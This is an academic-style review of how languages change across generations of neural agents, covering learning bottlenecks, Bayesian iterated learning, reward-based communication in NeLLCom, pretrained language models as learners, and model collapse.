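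Selection by length puts a parent in nearly the same position as a participant in the time condition, because shorter is better and nobody checks whether the utterance still identifies the meaning. The chain with ℓ = 3 never presented a trade-off between brevity and clarity, so its breakdown is poor evidence that networks handle one worse than people do. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants knew about the bonus and could choose only between two names, whereas a neural parent can keep leaving out more of the utterance.

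Even with a trade-off, 14 of the 40 participants in the combined condition did not settle on the best solution. Some used the short name for the rare object, for example. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that these pairs used it early by chance, found that it worked, and kept it because switching risked misunderstandings. Repetition alone doesn't explain the successful pairs, because their name for the frequent object became shorter over the trials while the rare object kept its long name.

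Some meanings in this experiment also come up more often than others, so it makes sense for people to use the one short name for a frequent meaning. In the chains, all paths are equally frequent, so there is no reason to give one path a shorter utterance than another with the same number of segments. A fairer test of Zipf's idea would make some paths far more frequent than others and include a listener who needs to understand them.

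Even in the condition with neither pressure, none of the participants used *zop* for both objects. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that people expect anything presented to them as a language to be useful for communication. The agents in the chain had no such expectation, and Lian and colleagues concluded that the speaker's training would have to include a measure of whether the listener understands.

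## Limiting how much each generation hears

Nobody hears every sentence of their language, yet people regularly produce and understand new ones. Some linguists think this limited exposure helps explain why languages have rules. In a chain, the learning bottleneck is the limit on how much of the parent's language a child hears. Simulations and human experiments have often used one, so Lian and colleagues added a bottleneck to their neural chains too.

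### Why hearing less should create structure

Suppose a language has names for 64 objects, each in one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. A holistic language gives every object its own unrelated name, while a compositional language needs only 16 words, eight for the colours and eight for the shapes. Each child hears the names of 32 objects, picked at random, and invents the rest.

Each child learning the holistic language keeps about half of its parent's names, so only about 2 of the original 64 are left after five generations. A child learning the compositional language fails to learn part of it only if a colour or shape is missing from the 32 objects, which happens about 4% of the time. The holistic language therefore keeps changing until some of its names happen to fit a pattern. Those names tend to last, because a child who has never heard them can work them out.

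In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2001) obtained compositional languages without natural selection, and measured how well the agents communicated only to report it. Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003) presented two more models in *Iterated Learning* and concluded that compositionality is a language's adaptation to "stimulus poverty", meaning that each learner hears little of the language.

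The bottleneck argument is about languages that generalise, which need not be short or even useful. A marker that repeats information already given by word order still follows a rule, so it passes through a bottleneck as easily as word order does. A language with one word for everything passes most easily, since a learner can learn it from a single example.

### What a chain converges to

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything. After hearing some data $d$, it gives a language $h$ the probability

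$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ is how likely a speaker of $h$ is to produce that data, and $P(d)$ is how likely the data is on average over all languages.

Their example has two languages, A and B, with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree about half of the objects. Each child sees one object, notes whether its parent uses the word for it, and then picks a language. Suppose parents make a mistake 5% of the time and every learner's prior for A is 60%. If the languages agree about the object, the probability of A stays at 60%. An example that fits only A raises the probability of A to 97%, and one that fits only B lowers it to 7%.

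The result depends on how the child turns these probabilities into a choice. It can sample, which means picking A 60%, 97% or 7% of the time, or it can always take the more probable language. The formulas give these probabilities that a learner speaks A:

| Generation | Sampling, chain starts with A | Sampling, chain starts with B | Most probable, chain starts with A | Most probable, chain starts with B |
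|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% | 98% | 53% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% | 96% | 94% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 95% | 95% |

With sampling, the chain forgets its first language and ends up at the prior. To see why it stays there, imagine that parents already speak A and B in the proportions of the prior. The data they produce then has exactly the probabilities $P(d)$ that Bayes' rule assumes, and children who sample end up with the same proportions again:

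$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

Whatever language a chain starts with, it drifts towards the learners' prior, because the first language affects the chain only once and the prior affects it in every generation. Kalish (2007) reports that chains of people who learned mathematical functions from one another also converged on the learners' biases.

Learners who choose the most probable language exaggerate their preference for language A from 60% to 95%. In this example, they would also end at 95% if their prior for A were 51% or 90%, because the end point depends on how often the languages agree and how often parents make errors. So a researcher who sees nearly every chain end with the same pattern can't tell whether the learners prefer it strongly or only slightly.

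If learners sample, the amount of data has no effect on where the chain ends, which complicates the case for the bottleneck. Griffiths and Kalish checked this in simulations with four compositional and 256 holistic languages, in which each child heard between one and ten examples. Compositional languages appeared as often as the prior predicted, however many examples the children heard.

The number of examples did matter for learners who took the most probable language. In one version, the prior was split evenly between compositional and holistic languages, which made each compositional language 64 times as probable as each holistic one. With one or two examples per learner, only compositional languages appeared. With ten, holistic languages also appeared, but only briefly. When compositional languages together had a prior of only 1%, learners never chose one. A tight bottleneck can therefore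 strengthen a preference that learners already have, but it can't create one.

The amount of data also affects how quickly a chain changes. If children in the two-language example heard ten examples instead of one and sampled, a chain that started with B would have only a 16% chance of speaking A after 20 generations, far from 60%. A neural child hears hundreds of thousands of utterances, so its chain may seem to copy the language faithfully after 20 generations because it has barely begun to move towards whatever the networks' biases favour. This is a good reason to restrict the data even if the theory of the bottleneck is wrong.

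### Removing half of the training data

Lian and colleagues tested a bottleneck on the mixed language, which has three kinds of utterance, by randomly removing half of the data in every generation before training the child. The language did not become more structured, and listening accuracy fell slightly faster than in the chain with all the data. The proportions of the three kinds of utterance changed in much the same way in both chains.

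Half the training set does not seem like much of a bottleneck. It still covers about 35,400 of the roughly 70,900 paths, and the language has only 12 words: four commands, three quantities and five markers. Even with only one utterance per path, the child would hear each of the 12 combinations of command and quantity about 14,000 times.

The restriction may have been even milder. Neither the 2021 paper nor Lian's thesis specifies whether the researchers removed whole paths or single path-utterance pairs. If they removed pairs, a path disappeared only when all six of its utterances did, a 1 in 64 chance, so the child still heard about 98% of the paths. Anyone who reruns the public code should check this first, because the experiment tests generalisation to unheard paths only if whole paths were missing.

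Either way, the child heard more than 200,000 utterances. By the formula used earlier for sampling accidents, the share of marked utterances would vary by about 0.10 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with 0.07 for the full data. Even with 1% of the data, it would vary by only 0.7 points. For accidents to be big enough to push a language towards one form, as they do in human chains, each child would have to hear only a few dozen utterances.

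A tighter limit might not have helped, because the mixed language has no irregularities for a bottleneck to remove. All three kinds of utterance follow rules that cover every path, so a child can extend each of them to paths it has never heard, and none clearly generalises better than the others. A shift would have to come from a preference in the networks, and 20 generations without a bottleneck had shown little sign of one.

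In the published samples from generation 10 of this chain, all six utterances for the path that Lian and colleagues use as their example are the same, with fixed order and markers. If the speaker still chose each kind of utterance a third of the time, six identical utterances would come up about once in 360 tries. This could be luck, since it is one path from one run. But the speaker may also have begun to tie each kind of utterance to particular paths, as people in Smith and Wonnacott's chains tied plural markers to particular nouns. Such a rule would not show up in the overall proportions, so detecting it would require sampling many utterances for each of a few hundred paths.

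The slightly faster loss of listening accuracy is also ambiguous, because the children may have learned less from training less. With half the data, each epoch has half as many weight updates, and training still stops after five epochs without progress. A control with all the paths but the same number of updates as the half-data condition would settle this.

### Replacing agents that invent their own code

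Generational turnover has had clearer effects on agents that start without a language. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, used a game with 32 objects, each with a colour and a shape. The speaker describes an object in two symbols, and the listener picks it out from five candidates. They kept one speaker but replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, 50 times. Topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings get similar messages, rose to 0.59 on average. With a single listener for the same total time, it fell to 0.51. The agents succeeded about 97% of the time in both setups.

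The effect is modest but well supported, because Li and Bowling ran each condition 1,000 times. It also depended on replacing all ten listeners at once, which raised the score to 0.59. When the listeners were replaced one after another, the score stayed around 0.56. The pressure comes from having to teach the same code repeatedly to listeners who don't know it. No speaker learns the code from a parent, so the experiment has no bottleneck in the usual sense.

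Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced both agents. Their objects have eight colours and eight shapes, as in the example at the start of this section. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. The researchers create a new speaker and a new listener with random weights.
2. In the learning phase, the speaker trains briefly on the objects and messages that the previous speaker left behind. The listener then trains on the new speaker's messages.
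3. In the interacting phase, the two play the game and both update their weights when the listener picks the right object.
4. In the transmitting phase, the speaker names every object, and these names become the training data for the next speaker.

Short training is essential because a network learns the regular parts of a code faster than the irregular ones. When it practises the message for a blue circle, its predictions for a blue box shift too, which helps if the code has one symbol for blue and hurts if it doesn't. A new speaker that trains on a poorly structured code therefore first becomes more regular than its teacher, then falls back to the teacher's level as it learns the exceptions. Stopping training early preserves the gain, and the next generation builds on it.

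The results over 80 generations show the effect of training time:

| Training rounds for each new speaker | Topographic similarity, last ten generations | Success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 95% |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 95% |

After 100 rounds the speaker has learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so each generation nearly starts over. Agents that were never replaced reached only about 0.3. Structure also helped with new objects. When Ren and colleagues kept 8 of the 64 objects out of training, agents from the chain succeeded on them 85% of the time, compared with 14% for agents that were never replaced. With 32 objects held out, the figures were 56% and 10%.

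Ren and colleagues limit training time rather than the number of objects a child hears about. The path agents train until their accuracy stops improving, by which point they have presumably learned the exceptions too. Lian and colleagues may therefore have chosen the wrong kind of bottleneck, but long training can't be the whole explanation, because even 8,000 rounds gave a score of 0.84.

The starting point probably matters more. Ren and colleagues begin with random messages, so nearly any change towards a pattern is an improvement that the chain can build on. The path languages are compositional from the first generation, and the open question is whether agents will drop a redundant cue. Faster learning of regular codes gives them no clear reason to drop it. The path chains also lack an interacting phase, which in the code-inventing chain removes messages that fit several objects and so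 keeps the code from shrinking to one word for everything.

Turnover doesn't guarantee structure even in these games. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents invented messages for how many there were of each of two kinds of object. Compositional codes took over in the chain when the researchers presented the input as a concatenation or an image, but not as a "bag". This fits Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, in which the chain can only bring out what the learners already find easy.

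### When a tighter limit only loses information

Prystawski and colleagues, whose model of accumulating knowledge came up earlier, put the limit in bits. A parent holds a belief $X$ and the child receives a distorted version $\hat{X}$. For a given limit $R$, the best possible transmission has the average error

$$D(R) = \min\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(X,\hat{X})\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad I(X;\hat{X}) \le R$$

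Here $d$ measures how far the received belief is from the original, and $I$ is the number of bits the received belief carries about the original. The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one outcome, updates its belief and passes it on.

After 20 generations, learners in chains limited to two or three bits did worse than those in chains that transmitted nothing. Below about seven bits, later generations never regained the first generation's accuracy. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains improved for a while and then levelled off. Chains with limits above 10 bits did almost as well as chains with perfect transmission.

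A limit of zero bits is already harmful, because even the best channel then gives every child the same compromise belief. In this model, each child believes that all three outcomes are equally likely, as firmly as if it had seen each of them three times, and one observation of its own can't correct that belief.

The bottleneck theory predicts gains from hearing less, but Prystawski's model mostly shows losses. This is because its learners are estimating something outside the chain, so only new observations can replace what a parent fails to pass on. In a holistic language, nothing outside the chain fixes the names, so a child can fill a gap with any name that fits a pattern. The path chains are more like Prystawski's model than they seem, because they start with a language that already works, and a child that fills a gap wrongly damages it. Cutting the data much further could easily cause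 breakdown before any structure appears, especially since the 2023 networks struggled to learn a flexible-order language from 480 meanings.

A more informative experiment would test whether a bottleneck removes irregular words. The researchers could add special words for a few hundred paths to the fixed-order language, much as English has "went" instead of the regular "goed", and train separate chains on 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the paths. They would need several sizes because the effect may appear suddenly as the size changes, as it did for Prystawski and colleagues. If these networks respond to a bottleneck as the theory predicts, then at some size the special words should disappear within a few generations, while the regular utterances survive and listeners still recover the paths.

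## Rewarding the speaker for being understood

When learners only copy, nothing stops a language from drifting towards one word for everything. Chains of human learners do drift this way. The review *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes an experiment in which labels for objects dropped out along the chain, and the language quickly lost the means to tell objects apart.

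Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, explained the structure of language as a trade-off between two pressures. Learning favours compressible languages, which a short set of rules can describe. Communication favours expressive ones, which keep different meanings apart. They tested the idea with simulated rational learners and with people, and Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews the results:

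| What participants did | Typical language |
|---|---|
| Learned and recalled it | Degenerate: a few words cover many meanings |
| Only communicated with it | Holistic: each meaning has its own unrelated word |
| Learned it from others and communicated with it | Compositional |

The path agents only learned and recalled a language. When passing the language to the next generation also favoured short utterances, it became degenerate too, with many paths described by the same utterance, "first right 1". In 2023, Lian and colleagues built a new simulation in which agents have to understand each other. To do so, they left out the passing of language from one generation to the next.

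### Learning the language, then using it

The framework is called NeLLCom, short for neural-agent language learning and communication. Each meaning is an unordered set of an action, a doer and a patient (who undergoes the action). There are ten characters and eight actions, and no character acts on itself, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 meanings.

The two languages are those of Fedzechkina's experiment with people, with the word "mk" as the marker. Lian and colleagues call them fix+op (fixed order, optional markers) and flex+op (flexible order, optional markers). If Tom chases Jerry, a speaker can say:

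| Utterance | Order | Share in fix+op | Share in flex+op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Jerry chase | subject first | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Tom Jerry mk chase | subject first | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jerry Tom chase | object first | none | 16.7% |
| Jerry mk Tom chase | object first | none | 33.3% |

In flex+op, "Tom Jerry chase" can also mean that Jerry chases Tom.

Each network only speaks or only listens. The speaker is a decoder with 128 gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The listener has 32, followed by three separate output layers that predict the action, the doer and the patient. Training has two phases of 60 epochs each, and the researchers repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

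In the first phase, the agents learn from the grammar's utterances for 480 of the 720 meanings. The remaining 240 are for testing. For a meaning $m$ and an utterance $u$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_I$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{I}\log p_S(w_i \mid w_{<i}, m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{listener}} = -\sum_{e \in m}\log p_L(e \mid u)$$

where $e$ runs over the three parts of the meaning, and $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that the speaker and the listener assign.

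In the second phase, the speaker produces its own utterance $\hat u$ and the listener tries to recover the meaning. The speaker's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comm}} = -r \sum_{i=1}^{I}\log p_S(\hat w_i \mid \hat w_{<i}, m), \qquad r = \sum_{e \in m}\log p_L(e \mid \hat u)$$

This is REINFORCE, a standard rule for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards instead of correct examples). The speaker needs such a rule because word choices are discrete, which makes it impossible to calculate how a tiny change in the speaker's weights would alter the listener's answer. Instead, the speaker samples an utterance, and the communicative reward $r$ determines how much to change the probability of producing that utterance.

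Since $r$ is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, it is never positive, and it is 0 only when the listener is certain of the right meaning. Otherwise, the rule as published lowers the probability of the sampled utterance, by more when the listener did worse, and raises the probability of the alternatives. If the listener gives each part of a clear utterance a probability of 99%, $r$ is about −0.03. If it is sure of the action but can't tell who is chasing whom, $r$ is about −1.40, and the push away from that utterance is about 46 times stronger. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* does the opposite, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its speakers learn only from successes.

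The formula also suggests why a pair of agents might settle on one word order. If a listener happens to read unmarked sentences as object-first 60% of the time, the speaker gets a reward of about −1.0 for an unmarked object-first sentence and about −1.8 for an unmarked subject-first one. The speaker then produces more object-first sentences, and hearing them strengthens the listener's bias.

The paper's text calls $r$ a cross-entropy loss, but its formula computes the negative cross-entropy, and a speaker trained with the wrong sign would learn to be misunderstood. The speaker's loss should treat $r$ as a constant, because passing the gradient through it to the listener would make the listener worse. The listener therefore needs its own loss, $-r$.

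### What changed once the agents communicated

In the first phase, the agents only reproduced the proportions of the input. In the second, they kept the subject-first order of fix+op and steadily dropped its markers. Understanding dipped at first and recovered by epoch 20. Of the 20 pairs, 17 ended with shorter utterances than the original grammar's, compared with 14 of the 20 people in Fedzechkina's fixed-order group. If each pair or person were equally likely to shorten their utterances or not, 17 or more of 20 would do so in about one experiment in 780, and 14 or more in about one in 17.

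Nothing in the reward directly favours short sentences. Lian and colleagues explain the loss of markers as a tendency to make the language more systematic as long as communication doesn't suffer. But marking every object would be just as systematic and closer to the starting point. The speaker may drop markers because the listener is slightly surer of a three-word sentence than of a four-word one, having less to remember. Accuracy counts only the listener's top choice, so it would not show this difference, but $r$ would. Comparing the average $r$ of marked and unmarked sentences after the first phase would test this explanation.

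The agents did not learn to save effort in general. By epoch 60, in about 15% of utterances, they failed to stop after a well-formed sentence and repeated the final words up to the ten-word limit. The researchers removed these repetitions before counting. That is reasonable for studying grammar, but if 15% of utterances have ten words and the rest average 3.5, the true average length is about 4.5 words, compared with 3.67 in the original language.

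In flex+op, object-first sentences became twice as common as subject-first ones, and use of the marker fell from 66.7% to about 55%. Fourteen agent pairs moved towards object-first order, two moved towards subject-first, and four showed no clear preference. In the human experiment, most people kept both orders and used the marker more.

Listeners' accuracy on new flex+op meanings rose from 38.7% to 61.5% by about epoch 40. Ambiguity was not the main reason accuracy started low, so it is doubtful that the rise is, as Lian and colleagues argue, strong evidence that the language became less ambiguous.

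The 83% a listener could reach by guessing on unmarked sentences is somewhat too high for new meanings. A listener that had seen only "Jerry chases Tom" in training might always read "Tom Jerry chase" that way, which would be wrong whenever the new meaning was the reverse. The separate output layers can also produce "Tom chases Tom". Together, these errors lower the ceiling to roughly 69%, still 30 points above what the listeners achieved.

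The comparison with familiar meanings is more informative. At the end of the first phase, the pairs scored 85.2% on these, more than 46 points higher than on new meanings. Both use the same ambiguous grammar, so the gap comes from poor generalisation. Lian and colleagues also point out that people understood the flexible-order language less well than the fixed-order one, but they scored 96% and 99%. Since 96% is above the 83% ceiling, the human test presumably left out most ambiguous sentences or accepted either reading.

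The average uncertainty of the language hardly changed during communication, and on familiar meanings the pairs only returned to their initial 85.2%. Most of the gain on new meanings therefore probably came from the networks generalising better and adapting to each other.

### Effort against uncertainty

Lian and colleagues test whether agents balance brevity and clarity by plotting the effort and uncertainty of each pair's language, as Fedzechkina did. Effort $E$ is the average number of words per utterance. Uncertainty $H$ is the conditional entropy of $g$ given $f$, the same kind of measure that Futrell and colleagues applied to word order in real languages. Here $f$ is the form the listener hears (two nouns and a verb, with a marker after the first noun, after the second, or missing) and $g$ indicates which noun is the subject. The paper's appendix swaps the names of these two sets. Read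 literally, it would give fix+op an initial uncertainty of 0.92 bits instead of the reported 0.

A good language keeps effort and uncertainty low. After communication, the flex+op pairs that used less effort tended to have more uncertainty. Lian and colleagues consider this trade-off their closest match to the human result.

Much of that line follows from the definitions. A marked sentence has four words and leaves no uncertainty. An unmarked one has three words and leaves at most one bit. If a share $s$ of sentences is unmarked, then $E = 4 - s$ and $H \le s$, which means that

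$$H \le 4 - E$$

for any language made of well-formed sentences. The original flex+op lies exactly on this limit. A pair moves below it only by making word order informative in its unmarked sentences.

| Language | Effort | Uncertainty | Highest possible uncertainty (4 − *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flex+op | 3.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pair 1: nearly always object-first and marked | 3.91 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
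| Pair 19: few markers, no strongly dominant order | 3.19 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Pair 20: 76% subject-first, markers mostly on the rest | 3.39 | 0.09 | 0.61 |

Pair 1 ended up with redundant coding, since it used a fixed order and marked almost everything anyway. A listener understands this language easily, and the reward has no reason to discourage it. Pair 19 went the other way and became hard to understand. Only pair 20 found the efficient solution of leaving the common order unmarked and marking the exception. (Lian's thesis gives its effort as 3.43, which changes little.)

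Lian and colleagues find it interesting that no agent pair increased both effort and uncertainty, as none of the people did. But no learner starting from flex+op could do so, because using more words leaves fewer unmarked sentences, which lowers the limit on uncertainty. The plot can show how many learners get below the line, and people did better on that measure. Several of them made the language both shorter and clearer, compared with one agent pair in 20.

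The agents also linked marking to word order, but often inefficiently. In 15 of the 20 pairs, markers disappeared mainly from subject-first sentences, although that was the rarer order for most pairs. If two thirds of sentences are object-first, marking only those takes 0.67 markers per sentence. Marking only the subject-first sentences takes 0.33 and is just as clear. People in Fedzechkina's experiment, by contrast, tended to mark the rarer order. The agents may favour sentences in which the marker comes early, as it does after a sentence-initial object. Lian's later work on differential case marking (marking some objects or subjects and not others) supports this, because the preferred order flipped when the marker went on subjects.

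### Breakdown under the reward

Near the end of the second phase, most of the 20 pairs stopped understanding each other. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of REINFORCE's gradients, a known weakness of the method. REINFORCE adjusts the speaker's whole way of speaking based on single sampled utterances, so its updates are noisy and can disrupt a language that already works.

The published reward could make this worse. It has no lower limit, so failures produce much stronger signals than successes. If a listener gives each part of the meaning a probability of only 1%, $r$ is about −13.8, more than 450 times as large as the signal from a well-understood utterance. The researchers' optimiser, Adam, limits how far one such spike can move the weights, but a series of them could still push the speaker away from what it had learned, causing more failures and more spikes. A standard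 remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually the average recent reward, so that an ordinary utterance causes almost no change.

Variance can't be the whole explanation, because a 2024 replication used the same rule, learning rate and number of rounds, and understanding was still high at the end. Its speaker was much smaller (16 units instead of 128) and was linked to the listener. Nobody has tested which difference mattered.

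Supervised self-play, which trains agents on a task and on human language at the same time, can also collapse late in training, as Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. So adding correct examples to the second phase of NeLLCom would not necessarily prevent a breakdown.

### Agents that speak and listen

Agents that only speak or only listen can't form a community, because no agent that hears a new expression can go on to use it. *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024) combines a speaker network and a listener network into one agent. The two networks share the numbers that represent words and the parts of meanings. They also learn through self-play, in which the agent's speaker sends utterances to its own listener and both learn from the result. When agents communicate with each other, each does one turn of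 self-play after every ten turns with others. A turn covers 320 meanings.

Sharing the representations was not enough by itself. The researchers paired agents whose languages favoured opposite orders, one 80% subject-first and the other 80% object-first, with few markers in either. Without self-play, the agents came to understand each other but could no longer understand their own utterances. In many pairs, one agent spoke only subject-first and the other only object-first, and each had learned to interpret the other's order.

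The earlier results largely held with 50 agents that only talked to themselves. Agents that had learned fix+op reduced marking from 67% to 50% and still understood 95% of new meanings. Only one agent clearly increased its marking. Agents that had learned flex+op understood about 75% of new meanings. They again favoured object-first sentences and kept markers on 70% of those, but on only 35% of subject-first ones.

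Lian and colleagues then changed the starting language, because over-matching alone would add markers to a language that already marks two thirds of its objects. They cut marking to 50% of objects and kept the two orders equally frequent. Agents that began with this neutral language were more likely to drop markers once they settled on an order.

The neutral language also served as a common starting point for studying contact between speakers of different languages. The researchers paired agents that had learned it with partners from several other languages, using 50 pairs for each combination:

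| Partner's starting language | What happened |
|---|---|
| The same neutral language | Most pairs settled on one order, more often object-first, with slightly fewer markers |
| 80% of either order, 20% markers | Pairs adopted the partner's main order and used even fewer markers |
| Both orders equally, 80% markers | The neutral agent settled on an order much as above but used more markers |
| 80% subject-first, 50% markers | Pairs became strongly subject-first, and most reduced markers |

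Pairs agreed faster and understood each other better when the partner had a strong preference for one order. An agent can therefore mark more or less depending on its partner, so a result from identical partners may not hold in a mixed community.

Finally, the researchers put agents with the neutral language into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 20. Each agent had about 200 turns with others, whatever the group size. Accuracy rose from 25% to between 60% and 80% at every group size. Larger groups produced fewer redundant languages and a clearer trade-off between word order and markers. The correlation between how variable a group's word order was and how often it used markers rose from 0.32 in pairs to 0.73 in groups of 20. Training pairs for twice as long raised their correlation only to 0.33, so more practice doesn't explain the difference.

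The direction of this effect agrees with experiments on people, in which larger groups develop more systematic languages, but its size is uncertain. To keep the total at 200 agents, the researchers ran 100 pairs and only ten groups of 20. With ten data points, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9, which overlaps with the range for pairs.

### Bringing the generations back

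All of these agents learn the designed language once and then change it among themselves, and no new agent learns the result. Lian and colleagues listed combining this setup with iterated learning as future work in 2023 and 2024, and Lian still listed it in a thesis in December 2025. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that passes a designed language from generation to generation and rewards speakers for being understood.

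Several recent studies come close. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used NeLLCom to study the distance between related words, but only within a single generation. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* trains populations with a reward, and its listeners also learn to reproduce the words they hear. But its agents invent their own vocabulary and send one-word messages, so there is no word order to study.

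De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, ran true generational chains in which each child has to recover meanings from its own signals. Meanings and signals are strings of 16 bits, so there are 65,536 of each. A child sees its parent's signals for only 320 meanings. It also practises on 480 meanings without seeing the parent's signals. It turns each meaning into a signal of its own, then tries to reconstruct the meaning from that signal. It makes 20 of these practice updates for each update on a parent's signal.

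Starting from arbitrary signals, the language became compositional within about 20 generations. It also gave each meaning its own signal and passed almost unchanged from parent to child. Although no other agent is listening, the practice acts like self-play and discourages the child from using one signal for many meanings.

Rewarding the speaker did not protect every language, however. When the researchers made some bits of the meaning much more likely to be 1 than others, children no longer reproduced their parents' signals, and the share of distinct signals fluctuated around 0.4. These chains also start without grammar, so they can't show whether learners drop a redundant marker.

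*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) offers a useful recipe for the missing experiment. Conversational agents trained to complete a task tend to drift away from human language and invent their own. To counter this, the method starts with a model trained on human data and then alternates between optimising task performance and imitation. It preserved syntax and solved the task better than standard baselines. Lu and colleagues later found that the resulting model still assigned lower probability to human text than one trained with supervised self-play, and they combined the two methods to reduce the weaknesses of each.

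The aim there was to stop a language from changing, while a linguist wants to see how it changes, but the alternation suits both aims. A NeLLCom chain could train a child on its parent's utterances, let it communicate with another child of the same generation, stop while accuracy is still high, and then have it teach the next child. In the 2024 replication, one round of communication halved the odds that a fixed-order sentence had a marker, from 2:1 to 1:1. If each generation halved the odds, marking would fall to about 6% after five generations. It might fall faster, since the agents that started from 50% marking dropped markers more quickly.

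The main danger is that communication also produces bad sentences, the problem that ruined the path chains. In Lian's experiments on differential case marking, the share of malformed utterances rose from around 10% before the reinforcement phase to between 21% and 25% after it. If these went straight into the next child's training data, more than a fifth of that data would be faulty. The parent could instead pass on only the utterances that its own listener interprets correctly. That filter would let through private conventions that only the parent understands, so a newly trained listener would have to check a sample of the utterances in every generation.

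## Using pretrained language models as the learners

Every agent in the path chains starts with random weights, so it learns language only from its parent. A large language model used as the learner has already learned English by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, so the parent's language has to compete with English. Chains can converge on the languages their learners were already biased toward, and a pretrained model has far more specific biases than a network with 20 hidden units.

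Researchers can pass on the parent's language by fine-tuning the child, which means continuing its training on the parent's output so that its weights change. Or they can put the parent's output in the child's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### The pull of English

*The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (Ring, 2026) measured this pull in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After the neutral opening "Suddenly, at midnight," sentences with the verb before the subject were 4.82 bits harder for the model to predict than sentences with the subject first, which makes the subject-first order about 28 times more probable. Ring then ran a chain of ten generations in which each generation's preferences set the mixture of orders for the next. The share of subject-first sentences rose from 92.0% at the start to above 99% by generation 5 and 99.8% at the end.

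The free-order chains of Chaabouni and colleagues also narrowed to fewer word orders, but which orders survived depended on the seed. GPT-2 had an obvious direction to move in, toward subject-first order. That shift is plausible, but Ring's numbers are less reliable. In the text, Ring reports a nearly constant preference for subject-first order regardless of word length, but the published table shows much smaller margins and one case where verb-first narrowly wins. Ring also doesn't make clear whether GPT-2's weights changed between generations.

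In other chains, Ring trained small networks from scratch at each generation and raised the penalty for mispredicting one of the words. The share of subject-first sentences stayed between about 49% and 52%. Ring calls the crossings of 50% sudden phase transitions, but reports no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be noise.

These runs showed that tokenisation matters when adding a least-effort pressure. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a standard tokeniser splits a long invented word into several. A longer word therefore gives the model more predictions to make. Ring avoided this by registering each invented word as a single token.

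Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, worked out where such a chain should end. Their learners see the parent's data $d_{t-1}$, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then use the language for a task that rules out every language that fails at it:

$$P_t(h) \propto \mathbf{1}[h \in H_{\text{eff}}]\; P(h \mid d_{t-1})$$

Here $h$ is a candidate language and $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of languages that can do the task. Each learner teaches the most probable remaining language. After enough generations, all the probability is on a single language, which is a peak of the learners' prior within $H_{\text{eff}}$.

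The task can remove a broken language, but it doesn't favor one working language over another. If the prior gives 41% to one good language, 39% to another and 20% to a useless one, the task removes the useless one, and the chain then loses the 39% language as well. Fixed order without markers and free order with markers both let a listener recover the meaning. If the theory holds, a model trained mostly on English should probably drift to fixed order without markers, even with a perfect listener. The chain can settle at a local peak of the prior, though, so a starting language near its own peak might survive. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping the chain early or adding examples of the less probable language by hand.

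A test of the theory prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B to infer which objects switch on a light and to write new examples for the next generation. The reported results support the theory, but the task is a reasoning puzzle whose rules have no grammar.

### Model collapse

The same process worries people who train models on web text, since earlier models write a growing share of it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models trained on their predecessors' output first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later produce output that hardly resembles it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as a case of iterated learning.

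Part of the argument needs no imperfect learner. If a form has probability $q$ and the parent produces $M$ samples, the form is missing from all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^M$$

In a sample of 50,000, a form that occurs on average once in 50,000 has a 37% chance of being missing. If it is missing, a learner that copies its data exactly never produces it, so the form is lost permanently. Eventually only one form survives, and each form's chance of surviving equals its original share.

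Random sampling has as little effect on common forms here as in the path chains. If two forms were used 70% and 30% of the time, with 50,000 samples per generation, one would take about 60,000 generations to replace the other, according to the standard formula for random drift in population genetics.

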